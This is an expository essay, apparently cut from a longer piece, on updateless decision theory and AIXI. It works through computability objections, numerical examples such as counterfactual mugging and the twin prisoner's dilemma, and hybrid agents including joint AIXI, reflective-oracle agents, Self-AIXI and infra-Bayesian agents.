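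For any computable predictor A, we can construct a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one to which A assigns the higher probability. A program can generate this sequence by running A, so another computable predictor, B, can include that program among its hypotheses. B soon predicts the sequence almost perfectly, while A gets every bit wrong, so their predictions never converge, however much data they receive.

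Defenders therefore have to give up either convergence or the hope that a real reasoner can use the prior. For AIXI, even giving up computability doesn't secure convergence, as Leike and Hutter showed with the dogmatic prior.

### "UDT uses the universal prior, so it is uncomputable"

UDT's rule doesn't include the universal prior. In McAllister's formula for UDT 1.1, a finite calculation can find the best policy if there are finitely many policies and possible histories, and if a program can calculate the utility function and the mathematical intuition.

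Here is a complete case. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega also gives you $250 if you would have paid on heads. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $60 if you would have paid on tails. Its predictions are always right. There are two world programs, one for each side of the coin, and each has a weight of one half. The agent finds its policy as follows:

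1. List the four policies.
2. For each policy, run both world programs. Wherever a program calls the agent's algorithm S, including inside Omega's prediction, use the policy's answer.
3. Average the two results.
4. Choose the policy with the highest average. If there is a tie, take the first on the list.

| On heads | On tails | Result after heads | Result after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
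| Pay | Pay | −$40 | +$150 | $55 |
| Pay | Refuse | −$100 | +$250 | **$75** |
| Refuse | Pay | +$60 | −$100 | −$20 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays on heads and refuses on tails. The calculation took eight runs of very short programs, and the mathematical intuition was just the ability to run them. If Omega were right only 90% of the time, each run would have two possible results to average, and the same policy would still have the highest average, $65.50 against $39.50 for the next best.

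Step 2 prevents an endless loop by using the policy's answer in place of each call. If S called Omega's routine and that routine called S again, neither would ever return an answer. Ties are not a problem either, because a computer can tell whether two sums of money are equal.

The objection therefore applies to a UDT agent whose weights come from the universal prior over all programs, but not to UDT's decision rule itself. Such an agent can be exactly as uncomputable as AIXI, because UDT chooses the same actions as AIXI when given the same environments, weights and rewards.

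The finite case answers only part of the computability objection to UDT, because Dai wanted a theory that handles more than coin games. *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that a general decision theory should by default consider all mathematical structures, since we can't rule out that they all exist. Working out which statements about them are true is harder than anything AIXI has to do. Even the set of all truths about whole numbers lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Dai limits the agent to the mathematics it can reason about or form intuitions about, so it wouldn't need to know all of this. But the result then depends on how good those intuitions are.

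### "An uncomputable agent cannot find itself in a computable universe"

A version of AIXI based on UDT would probably be uncomputable, as AIXI is, and it is unclear how an uncomputable agent could find itself inside a computable universe. This objection comes from the discussion below *Does Solomonoff always win*, a 2011 forum post. Nesov had suggested that somebody write up such a hybrid, and another participant had tried a few days earlier but given up for this reason.

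The worry is serious for UDT because a UDT agent affects the world only where the world runs its algorithm. If no program can compute S, no world program runs S. The agent's choice would then have no effect, so every policy would be equally good.

Nesov replied that this took AIXI too literally, and that AIXI was better understood as "advice to aspiring superintelligences", a mathematical definition of the action an agent *should* take. No real agent can always take that action, just as no real calculator can print every digit of π, but the definition is still meaningful.

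This reply works for AIXI. AIXI's environments don't have to contain AIXI, so the definition is consistent whether or not anyone could build the agent.

The reply is less satisfactory for UDT, for a reason the other participant noticed. If a real, limited agent will choose A, an ideal calculator that knows this could conclude that B would have earned a billion dollars and C a trillion. The calculator would again be reasoning from a false supposition, that the agent chooses B or C.

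Nesov suggested that the ideal calculator could instead consider which arguments the agent would discover if it had longer to think. When asked how to make this precise, Nesov switched to selecting the worlds whose history depends on the agent's strategy and reading off the rewards in each. Nesov then noticed that if one world contains several copies of the agent with different rewards, it isn't clear which reward counts.

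The ideal policy may also be bad advice for a limited program. Such a program will sometimes fail to follow it, and the best policy for an agent that makes mistakes may differ from the best policy for one that doesn't. Someone who can't swim well shouldn't take the route across the lake, even if it is the fastest for a perfect swimmer. Nesov's reply gives no reason to think that coming close to the ideal policy leads to results that are close to ideal.

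None of this affects the coin game, where S is a short program that stops after eight small runs and Omega can predict S by running it. You could put S, Omega and the coin in one file, and the agent would then act in a computable universe that contains it.

### "UDT assumes a computable universe"

UDT doesn't assume that the world is computable, since Dai's worlds don't have to be programs. AIXI comes closer to assuming this, because its main guarantees require the true environment to be in its mixture.

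When Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, asked how to handle uncertainty without a universal prior, Yudkowsky defended the prior, which AIXI uses, by replying that it "isn't trying to assume the universe is computable." It is meant to do at least as well as any *computable* way of assigning probabilities to the universe. A human who reasons about an uncomputable world is still carrying out a computation, so the mixture already includes that reasoning.

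*Does Solomonoff always win* tests this answer with games in which a human and a Solomonoff predictor face the same sequence of bits, which may be uncomputable. In the first game, each player gives a probability for the next bit and scores the logarithm of the probability they gave to the bit that occurs. The human can't win by more than a fixed amount, however long the game lasts. For instance, if the human's method has a weight of 1/1,024 in the mixture, that amount is 10 points with base-2 logarithms.

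Dai proposed another game in which each player must call each bit of a sequence as 0 or 1, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. If every bit is the opposite of the predictor's call, the predictor loses a dollar every round. A player who always calls 0 and a player who always calls 1 have opposite totals, so at any moment at least one of them has a total of zero or more.

The predictor's probabilities approach one half on this sequence, which is a sensible way to represent ignorance. The loss comes mainly from the game's rules, which turn a tiny difference from one half into a loss of a whole dollar. One commenter thought this made the game unfair, and the reply was that life sometimes forces you to choose too.

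A better defence is that you could construct a sequence like this against any deterministic method, so it isn't a particular weakness of Solomonoff's. Yudkowsky thought such hostile sequences were exceptional. But as the post points out, you need probabilities for uncomputable worlds to call them rare, and the universal prior doesn't provide those.

Another of Dai's examples involves no adversary and uses the busy beaver numbers. BB(*n*) is the largest number of 1s that a simple computer with *n* internal states can print before it stops, and it eventually grows faster than any computable function. In the example, a sequence of bits is all 1s except in rounds BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. The prize for correctly betting on 0 is so large that even a chance of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ justifies the bet.

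After each 0, AIXI considers simple rules for where the next one will be, such as "in a round twice as late as the last". Many of these rules are short enough for AIXI to act on, so it bets on 0 in many rounds and loses. It misses the next actual 0, because specifying that round takes far more than 100 extra bits. Someone who recognises the pattern bets on 1 in every round. They miss the 0s too, but they never lose by betting on 0 in the wrong round, so their lead over AIXI grows forever.

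Critics replied that this person starts with an unfair advantage, because they know what the sequence is. Dai answered that the usual argument for AIXI is that in computable environments it eventually does about as well as any computable agent, including one with inside knowledge. The example shows that this claim doesn't extend to uncomputable environments, but not that AIXI does badly in most of them.

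Dai's argument from Berry's paradox goes further and suggests that no replacement prior could cover everything. For any prior you can define, there is a first string of bits to which it gives a probability below one in a googol. That description of the string is short, so a truly universal prior should give the string a reasonable probability, but by definition this one doesn't. UDT doesn't assume a computable universe, but anyone who wants to give a UDT agent weights for *all* possible worlds still faces this paradox.

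### "UDT has to forecast the world accurately"

UDT only has to put the best policy first. Its estimates can be badly wrong as long as the errors don't change the order.

In the original counterfactual mugging, paying is worth an average of 50 + 5,000*p* dollars if Omega predicts correctly with probability *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.99 but the agent believes it is 0.6. The agent values paying at $3,050 instead of the true $5,000, but it still pays because it values refusing at only $2,100. With a slightly larger error, believing *p* was 0.5, it would value paying at $2,550 and refusing at $2,600, and would wrongly refuse.

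The objection is therefore wrong about what UDT needs, but ranking policies is still hard when the agent never sees the results of the ones it rejects. AIXI also acts only on a ranking, but it bases that ranking on forecasts it can partly test against its percepts.

#### The same confusion in reverse

Readers can also mistake a description of AIXI for one of UDT. In 2014, MIRI, a research institute that worked on such theories, released Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can inspect and rewrite one another's programs. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein created it to study agents that are part of their environment.

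In the forum discussion of Botworld, one participant described a game that AIXI should lose. AIXI's robot starts on the left square, and its goal is to get a valuable item there from a robot on the right square. The second robot will bring the item over only if another robot has stood next to it for two turns and is running the smallest program that never does anything. To win, AIXI's robot has to walk over and replace its own code with that program.

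According to this participant, AIXI would work out that the best program moves right and rewrites itself. AIXI would then copy that program's outputs, moving right and afterwards doing nothing. But it would still be running AIXI's code, so the second robot would stay where it was.

Another participant objected that this agent wasn't AIXI. AIXI is a reinforcement learner, and nobody should expect it to do well in a short game that it plays once. The agent in the example did no learning, and the objector wondered whether its inventor was thinking of something like UDT. The objector also found a mistake in the example. If the robot's possible outputs include rewriting itself, it would copy that step along with the best program's other outputs, and it would win.

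The first participant replied that the example assumed AIXI had already trained on the game, and promised a fuller argument in a later post.

The reply deals with the complaint about learning, at least in principle, because a trained AIXI is still AIXI and you can reasonably ask what it would do next. Training would be awkward in this game, though, because a robot that finds the winning move is no longer running AIXI, and someone would have to restore it before it could play again.

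The suggestion about UDT was also mistaken, because a UDT agent can respond to evidence and considers every place where the world depends on its algorithm. The agent in the example failed because it overlooked its own code, the kind of mistake critics attribute to AIXI.

*Failures of an embodied AIXI* makes a similar argument about AIXI*tl* and a game of precommitment. A commenter replied that the program that beats AIXI*tl* wins because its designer knew the rules, not because it understands that it is part of the world. The same is true of many of UDT's victories over AIXI. In the coin game, the UDT agent received the two world programs in advance, while AIXI would have had to discover how Omega behaves.

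### Objections to UDT that hold

#### Too many policies

With 2 actions and 100 possible inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion policies per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Dai expected a real agent to use a cleverer method than trying every policy.

With 100 inputs and two possible outputs for each, the agent doesn't always have to check all 2¹⁰⁰ policies. If the output for one input never affects the value of the output for another, the agent can choose each output separately, which takes 200 checks. If the inputs fall into 10 groups of 10, and only inputs in the same group affect one another, it takes 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 checks.

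But the world programs may not have such a convenient structure. Suppose each one reads the agent's answers to three of the 100 inputs and pays a dollar if at least one answer matches a pattern. Finding the best policy is then the maximum satisfiability problem. No algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most experts believe is false.

Planning takes just as much computation for AIXI. With two actions and two possible percepts in each cycle, a search 50 cycles ahead has to cover 4⁵⁰ futures, which is also 2¹⁰⁰. So this objection is sound, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

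#### Recognising the agent's algorithm

A UDT agent running a program S needs to know which parts of a world compute the same function as S. No program can determine this in every case. Suppose one could. To find out whether some program H ever stops, you could write a program Q that runs H and then, if H stops, does whatever S would do. Q gives the same outputs as S if H stops and gives no output if it doesn't. Testing whether Q matches S would therefore solve the halting problem.

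The question is whether, for every input, there is a step at which Q gives the same answer as S. If S has infinitely many possible inputs, this is a Π₂ question, and even a series of improving guesses can't always settle it. AIXI never has to answer this question, because it is defined as being outside the environment.

The difficulty disappears if the agent has only a few inputs and every world program has a time limit, because the agent can then run each program on each input and compare the answers. World programs with a clearly labelled call to S, as in the coin game, are easier still, but neither simplification applies to the physical world.

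#### No efficient mathematical intuition

A fast and reliable mathematical intuition would make both of the previous problems much less serious. The agent could use it to estimate a promising policy's value without running every world program, and to judge how closely a predictor's answer depends on the agent's without proving that the two algorithms match. Logical inductors are the best-developed candidate, but they are far too slow, and their estimates are unreliable for actions the agent won't take.

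It is also unclear what a good approximation of UDT would be, because nobody has given a general definition of the correct value of a policy that the agent won't follow. If an agent's estimate of every policy's value is within $5 of the correct value, the policy it chooses can be at most $10 worse than the best, because it might have overrated the chosen policy by $5 and underrated the best one by $5. This bound only makes sense if every policy has a correct value. Every action open to AIXI has a definite value, even if it is hard to calculate, which is why Leike and Hutter could prove that nearly optimal AIXI is limit computable.

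## Attempts to combine the two

After listing AIXI's faults, Nesov suggested in 2011 that somebody write up a "UDT-AIXI" without them. Nesov expected this to be fairly easy, but it turned out to be hard. Most of the agents that researchers have since built on AIXI are part of the world they model, as a UDT agent is, but they still update on their observations as AIXI does.

| Agent | What it keeps from AIXI | What it shares with UDT | Does it choose a policy from a fixed prior? |
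|---|---|---|---|
| UDT-AIXI | The universal prior and reward | World programs that contain the agent, and a choice between whole policies | Yes |
| Joint AIXI | The universal prior, reward and long-range planning | Hypotheses that cover the agent's own actions | No, it updates |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | Everything except the range of environments | Worlds that can contain agents like itself | It updates, but as with AIXI this makes no difference |
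| Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI | Reward and updating | An agent that has to predict what it will do | No, they update |
| Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence | A simplicity prior and updating | Hypotheses about whole universes, agent included | No, it updates |
| Infra-Bayesian agents | Learning from percepts | Keeping to the plan that looked best in advance | In effect yes, although they also update |

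### UDT-AIXI

Nesov's recipe takes UDT 1.1 and fills in the parts that Dai had left open:

1. List all world programs and weight them by the universal prior.
2. Keep the ones that contain the agent, meaning that what happens in them depends on the agent's policy.
3. For each policy, find the reward that the agent receives in each of those worlds.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the prior, without updating.

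This would deal with most items on Nesov's list. Two identical agents would cooperate, and a world with 1,000 copies of the agent would count only once.

Step 3 causes trouble when a world contains several instances of the agent that have seen different things. Suppose one instance sees a red light and another sees a blue light. Under one policy, each gets a reward of 0.6. Under another, the red instance gets 1 and the blue one gets 0.1. The first policy has the higher total, 1.2 against 1.1, but the second is better for the red instance. AIXI never faces this choice, because each of its hypotheses produces percepts for a single agent. The builder of a UDT-AIXI could program it to maximize the total, but that rule for combining rewards would be the builder's, and the agent couldn't learn it from its own reward signal. Nesov wondered whether the idea of reinforcement learning breaks down here.

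A researcher who later tried to write the algorithm down ran into a different problem. In this version, an environment can at any time supply a string of observations and get back the action that the agent would take after seeing them. You can treat the search for the best policy as a game with one player for each possible string of observations, where all players receive the same payoff. The best policy without randomisation is a *Nash equilibrium* of this game, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own action. But a bad policy can be an equilibrium too, as in Dai's game with labels, where the copies could get stuck on the arrangement that paid $10 instead of $20.

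Randomisation creates a further problem. Suppose an environment queries the agent's action twice after the same observations, and gives a reward of 1 if the two answers match. The policies "always left" and "always right" each earn 1. In ordinary game theory, mixing two equally good options does not lower the expected reward. But if the agent tosses a coin for each query, the answers match only half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. This is a flaw in the model, because one agent in one situation should take one action, however many times the environment queries that action.

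The obvious fix is to toss all the coins beforehand and use the resulting complete policy everywhere. But a complete policy covers infinitely many histories, so nobody can write it down in advance. Recording each answer when the environment first queries it works unless an environment keeps making queries forever without producing a percept. The construction relied on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that supplies a percept even then, but doesn't record the answers that percept was based on. The agent's later actions might therefore contradict those answers. The researcher also considered an oracle that draws one complete set of answers to be used everywhere, but couldn't use the existence theorem for ordinary reflective oracles. The algorithm had too many faults to publish, and the researcher couldn't show that it had any of its intended properties.

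*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* objects to giving an agent a universal prior that it never revises, and fixing the randomisation would not remove that objection. The post says that researchers on AIXI-like agents have encouraged this mistake by thinking so much about collections of possible environments. It exempts Hutter, much of whose work is about whether an agent comes to do well in the *true* environment.

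### Joint AIXI

A simpler change is to let AIXI predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter define *joint AIXI* by applying Solomonoff's original prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent still plans to the end of its life and updates, but its actions now change the weights of its hypotheses.

This makes joint AIXI a kind of evidential agent. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the twin prisoner's dilemma. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1. If the agent assumes it cooperates, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the chance that the twin cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it assumes it defects, the chance is 0.18. With the earlier payouts, cooperating is worth 3 × 0.82 = $2.46 and defecting is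 worth 1 + 4 × 0.18 = $1.72, so it cooperates. AIXI would put the twin's chance of cooperating at one half whatever it did, and would defect.

Joint AIXI has a weaker guarantee about learning than AIXI. AIXI's forecasts converge because its mixture contains the true environment. For the same guarantee, joint AIXI's mixture would also have to contain the true source of its actions. That source is joint AIXI itself, which is not in the mixture because it is harder to compute than any hypothesis there. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

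Wyeth and Hutter use a very simple test environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward, a pattern that a person watching would soon notice. AIXI's mixture includes this environment, so the probability it assigns to the rewards so far never falls below a fixed positive bound, however many there are. For joint AIXI, they prove that some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero. On such a sequence, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will copy its action.

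This can happen because of how the hypotheses are weighted. The hypothesis that the actions are coin tosses and the rewards copy them predicts every reward correctly, but it halves the probability it assigns to the history at every action. A hypothesis that predicts actions better can gain weight relative to it, even if it predicts rewards worse. The harmful sequences can't be computable, since otherwise the mixture would contain a program that predicted both the actions and the rewards.

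*Normalisation* partly fixes this problem. Solomonoff's prior leaves some probability unassigned. Suppose it gives the correct next reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.006, with the rest unassigned. Dividing both by their sum raises the correct one to 0.99. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change, joint AIXI's forecasts converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

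They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. An adversary can find the harmful sequences, but joint AIXI picks its actions to earn reward, and whether it would ever choose one is also open. AIXI's mixture is not clearly the better predictor in general, either. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that joint AIXI's forecasts are sometimes much better, because it also learns from its own actions.

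They mention another mixture that may be more promising. Its hypotheses can predict actions, but their weights change only according to how well they predict percepts. It gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, and the same is true relative to joint AIXI's mixture.

### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's difficulty is one form of the *grain of truth* problem, which is to find a set of strategies that contains the best response to any reasonable mixture of its members. Without such a set, agents learning about one another can't all have the truth among their hypotheses.

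Solutions for small cases have existed since the 1990s. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round and then defect, and will defect forever if anyone defects sooner. After any defection, the best response is to keep defecting. Before then, a player who expects the other to defect in round 10 may do best to defect in round 9. Both responses are strategies that the players already consider possible, so their beliefs are consistent. But this solution covers only one game, whose rules both players know.

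Larger sets lead to a regress. If each player runs the other's program to predict its move, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever moves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a reflective oracle. You give the oracle a program, an input, a possible output and a number *p*, and ask whether the program's chance of giving that output is above *p*. The program may itself call the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the chance is above *p* and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

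The oracle avoids contradictions because it can randomise its answers. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether its own chance of printing "A" is above one half, then print "B" if the answer is yes and "A" if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints "A" exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer. For programs that may run forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

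An agent with this oracle can find the probability of any percept without running the environment. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of width 1/1,024. To compare two actions, the agent describes a program that prints "left" with probability one half plus half the difference in their values. If left is worth 0.6 and right 0.5, that probability is 0.55, and the oracle answers that it is above one half. Exact ties kept an ordinary program from settling on AIXI's action, but the oracle may answer at random in a tie, which does no harm because either action will do.

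The agent and every environment in its mixture are now ordinary programs with access to an oracle. A version of AIXI built this way can therefore include another agent of the same kind among its hypotheses, and the usual convergence results apply when the two interact.

No program can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one in the limit. The agents built on that oracle are therefore limit computable, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that no one has shown this for exact AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues' main theorem is that some limit-computable strategies, which use Thompson sampling to explore, learn to play any computable game with any number of players, even if no player knows the rules at the start. For any margin, the probability that a player's strategy is within that margin of the best response to the others approaches 1.

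This result concerns AIXI's kind of rationality, not UDT's. The reflective oracle lets the agent correctly describe worlds that contain a perfect Omega or a twin, but it doesn't change how the agent evaluates its options in them. Omega can predict the agent perfectly by asking the oracle what the agent would do on heads. But when the agent compares paying with refusing, it treats the answer Omega gets as a fixed part of the environment, so it refuses. It also defects against a twin in a single game if, under its hypotheses, the twin's move is independent of its own.

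Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a rival approach, raised a practical doubt in an interview on the podcast AXRP. She called the construction "very fragile" because the agents have to share the same kind of oracle and prior before they meet. Two machines from different builders would have no reason to share these.

### Agents that have to predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced in 2023, keeps one mixture over environments and another over policies that it might be following. In each cycle it looks only one action ahead. It estimates the value of each action, assuming it will then behave as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

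Wyeth finds two gaps in this theory. The convergence proof requires the agent's real policy to be among the policies it considers, but Self-AIXI's inventors gave no example where this holds. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles. The proof also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", which Wyeth thinks comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Wyeth's "sink or swim" example shows what can go wrong. An agent that swims very well wants to reach a nearby island from the one it is on. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI plans its later actions, so it values jumping in at 1 and jumps. An agent that only predicts its later actions may give itself a 40% chance of swimming once it is in the water. It then values jumping at 0.4, stays on the beach, and never finds out that it would have swum.

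Wyeth's proposal, *self-reflective AIXI*, uses a single mixture over actions and percepts, as joint AIXI does, but builds it from programs with access to a reflective oracle. This makes the agent one of its own hypotheses, which removes joint AIXI's difficulty. The agent also looks only one action ahead and treats that action as evidence. The choice between one mixture and two matters little because, with reflective oracles, both approaches give any history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent that starts out believing it is separate from its world can therefore learn otherwise, and vice versa.

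Self-reflective AIXI handles the robot in the irradiated rooms better than AIXI. Suppose the robot earns 3 for cleaning a room and loses 10 when radiation makes it misbehave, which happens on 40% of visits. After enough visits, self-reflective AIXI expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2 from going in, so it stays out. AIXI would plan to behave properly and expect 3 every time. Planning many actions ahead would remove the self-reflective agent's fear of swimming, but only by restoring AIXI's assumption that it will always do what it plans. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

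Wyeth hoped to prove that self-reflective AIXI does nearly as well as possible if it is nearly certain what the true environment is and that it will keep following its own rule. A note on the post marks this theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate actions that it won't take. In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will follow its rule, and the rule keeps it on the beach. That 99% rules out jumping, so the agent's expectations about what would happen in the water come entirely from the remaining 1%, under which it might sink. This is related to the five-and-ten problem. Wyeth thinks a special "cooperative" oracle might help, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

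Wyeth has not yet studied how the agent would play against copies of itself. It is also unclear what would happen if the agent read its own source code and became almost certain of its next action. Its prior gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it would never have to divide by zero, but the probabilities of the other actions could become extremely small.

### Universes that contain the agent

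*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mostly at Google, develops the same idea at much greater length. Its agents form beliefs about *universes*, each of which includes the agent, its way of learning and everything around it. An agent updates on everything that happens, including its own actions, and judges each option by what it would expect to happen if it learned it had taken that option.

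This gives the agents a reason, based on the simplicity prior, to cooperate with their twins. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe an agent. Adding a second agent that runs the same program might take only ten more bits, while adding an unrelated agent of equal complexity would take another 1,000. The prior therefore favours the universe with twins by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰. The team proves more generally that under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. A very simple opponent, such as one that always defects, also takes few bits to describe, so a sensible agent would still want evidence that it had met a twin.

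The team also proves that if the true universe is among such agents' hypotheses, they come to play an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is close to the best one by its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to the others'. The team draws on the work on reflective oracles for the condition about the true universe. This equilibrium allows mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which a Nash equilibrium rules out. But because it is subjective, agents could also settle into a worse pattern if they have mistaken beliefs about actions they never try.

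In Newcomb's problem, these self-predicting agents behave like the evidential agents that Everitt and colleagues studied. None of the self-predicting agents is updateless, so they refuse to pay in a single counterfactual mugging. Anyone who shares Wyeth's worries about updateless agents will see this as an advantage.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alex Appel for agents whose world is too complicated to be among their hypotheses. Unlike an ordinary hypothesis, which has to give a probability to everything, an infra-Bayesian one can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One such hypothesis is that every second bit of a sequence is 0, with no forecast for the other bits, which could even be uncomputable. Formally, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit its description.

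Because the set offers no probabilities for what it leaves open, the agent assumes the worst:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in H_i} E_\mu^\pi[U]$$

Here Hᵢ is a hypothesis, wᵢ is its prior weight, and μ is one of the distributions in Hᵢ. The last term is the expected utility of policy π if μ is true. The agent finds the worst case within each hypothesis, averages these over the hypotheses, and picks the policy with the highest result. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected utility.

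*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. One lever pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, perhaps an opponent, picks the exact values each time. The agent pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It won't switch even after a long run in which the first lever does better, because an opponent could have arranged that run to lure it into switching.

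#### How it pays Omega

An infra-Bayesian agent needs only a hypothesis in which Omega predicts something and a false prediction would bring infinite reward, not one in which Omega reads its policy. The agent will never see evidence against this hypothesis, because Omega is never wrong. Since the agent plans for the worst, it can ignore the cases with infinite reward, which leaves only those in which Omega predicts correctly. Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial version that treats a false prediction as a contradiction. The set of distributions is then empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

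The agent also needs to update without abandoning its plan. If it only updated each distribution in the set, it would ignore the tails branch after seeing heads, and refuse to pay. Each distribution therefore has a scale, which records how probable the present branch was, and an *offset*, which records the value of the branches that the evidence has ruled out. The numbers below are for Dai's version of counterfactual mugging, in which the agent starts with $100, after the coin has landed heads.

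| What Omega predicted | Offset from tails | Total if the agent pays | Total if the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will pay | 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 | 0.5 × $0 + $5,050 = $5,050 | Infinite |
| It will refuse | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | Infinite | 0.5 × $100 + $50 = $100 |
| Worst case | | **$5,050** | $100 |

The agent pays, and the two worst-case values equal the averages that UDT calculated before the toss. In Newcomb's problem, this method gives the same answer as an evidential agent that is sure Omega's prediction is right. In the coin-toss problem, the method and the evidential agent disagree because an evidential agent has no offset.

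#### Conditions on the claim

Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism solves "a very large class" of the problems that UDT was invented for, and that nobody had fully formalised UDT before. The discussion of *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the posts that set out the theory, makes the slightly more modest claim that it captures "most of UDT". The exact claim is that an agent facing the same finite problem repeatedly will eventually get as much reward as the best policy in UDT's sense would, provided that its prior includes a suitable hypothesis. Guarantees of this kind also usually assume that no mistake is irreversible.

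Another condition, *pseudocausality*, is that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because heads comes up half the time. A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes violates it. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that you would take that box alone on seeing it full. In the worst case, Omega wrongly predicts that you would take both and leaves the large box empty. You never see it full, so your choice never contradicts the prediction and the infinite reward is never triggered.

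A little noise fixes this. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the box is full regardless, a wrong prediction might be discovered, and a tiny chance of an infinite reward is worth an infinite amount. The agent can create the noise itself by occasionally acting at random, as many learners already do. Kosoy found this workable but "a little hacky", and wasn't sure whether to expect the agent to succeed in such problems at all.

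The offset also revives the argument about old priors, because it lets a world that the evidence has ruled out keep influencing the agent. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* calls this a tax. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked Kosoy from what point somebody who adopts infra-Bayesianism in middle age should start the calculation. Kosoy hadn't considered the question, but leaned towards acting as if one had been an infra-Bayesian since birth. *Pitfalls* advises people to start from what they know now instead.

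#### The first working agents

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between levers and can describe each lever's payouts only by a set of probability distributions. The paper proves upper limits on how much the agent loses while it learns. In one special case, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The paper leaves open how to extend these results to reinforcement learning in general.

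Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian learning program. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box holds $10 or nothing and the open one holds $1. The program takes only the closed box whenever the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, which is the correct threshold. But they gave it the payouts and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They also didn't test it on counterfactual mugging.

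Their other main experiment measured how much reward an agent loses by being pessimistic. One of two levers gave a reward more often, but in "risky" worlds it also had a small chance of a 1,000-point penalty. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that assumed only 1% were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent still avoided the better lever. Its median loss compared with the best policy was 39.6, while a Bayesian agent with the right prior lost 0.4.
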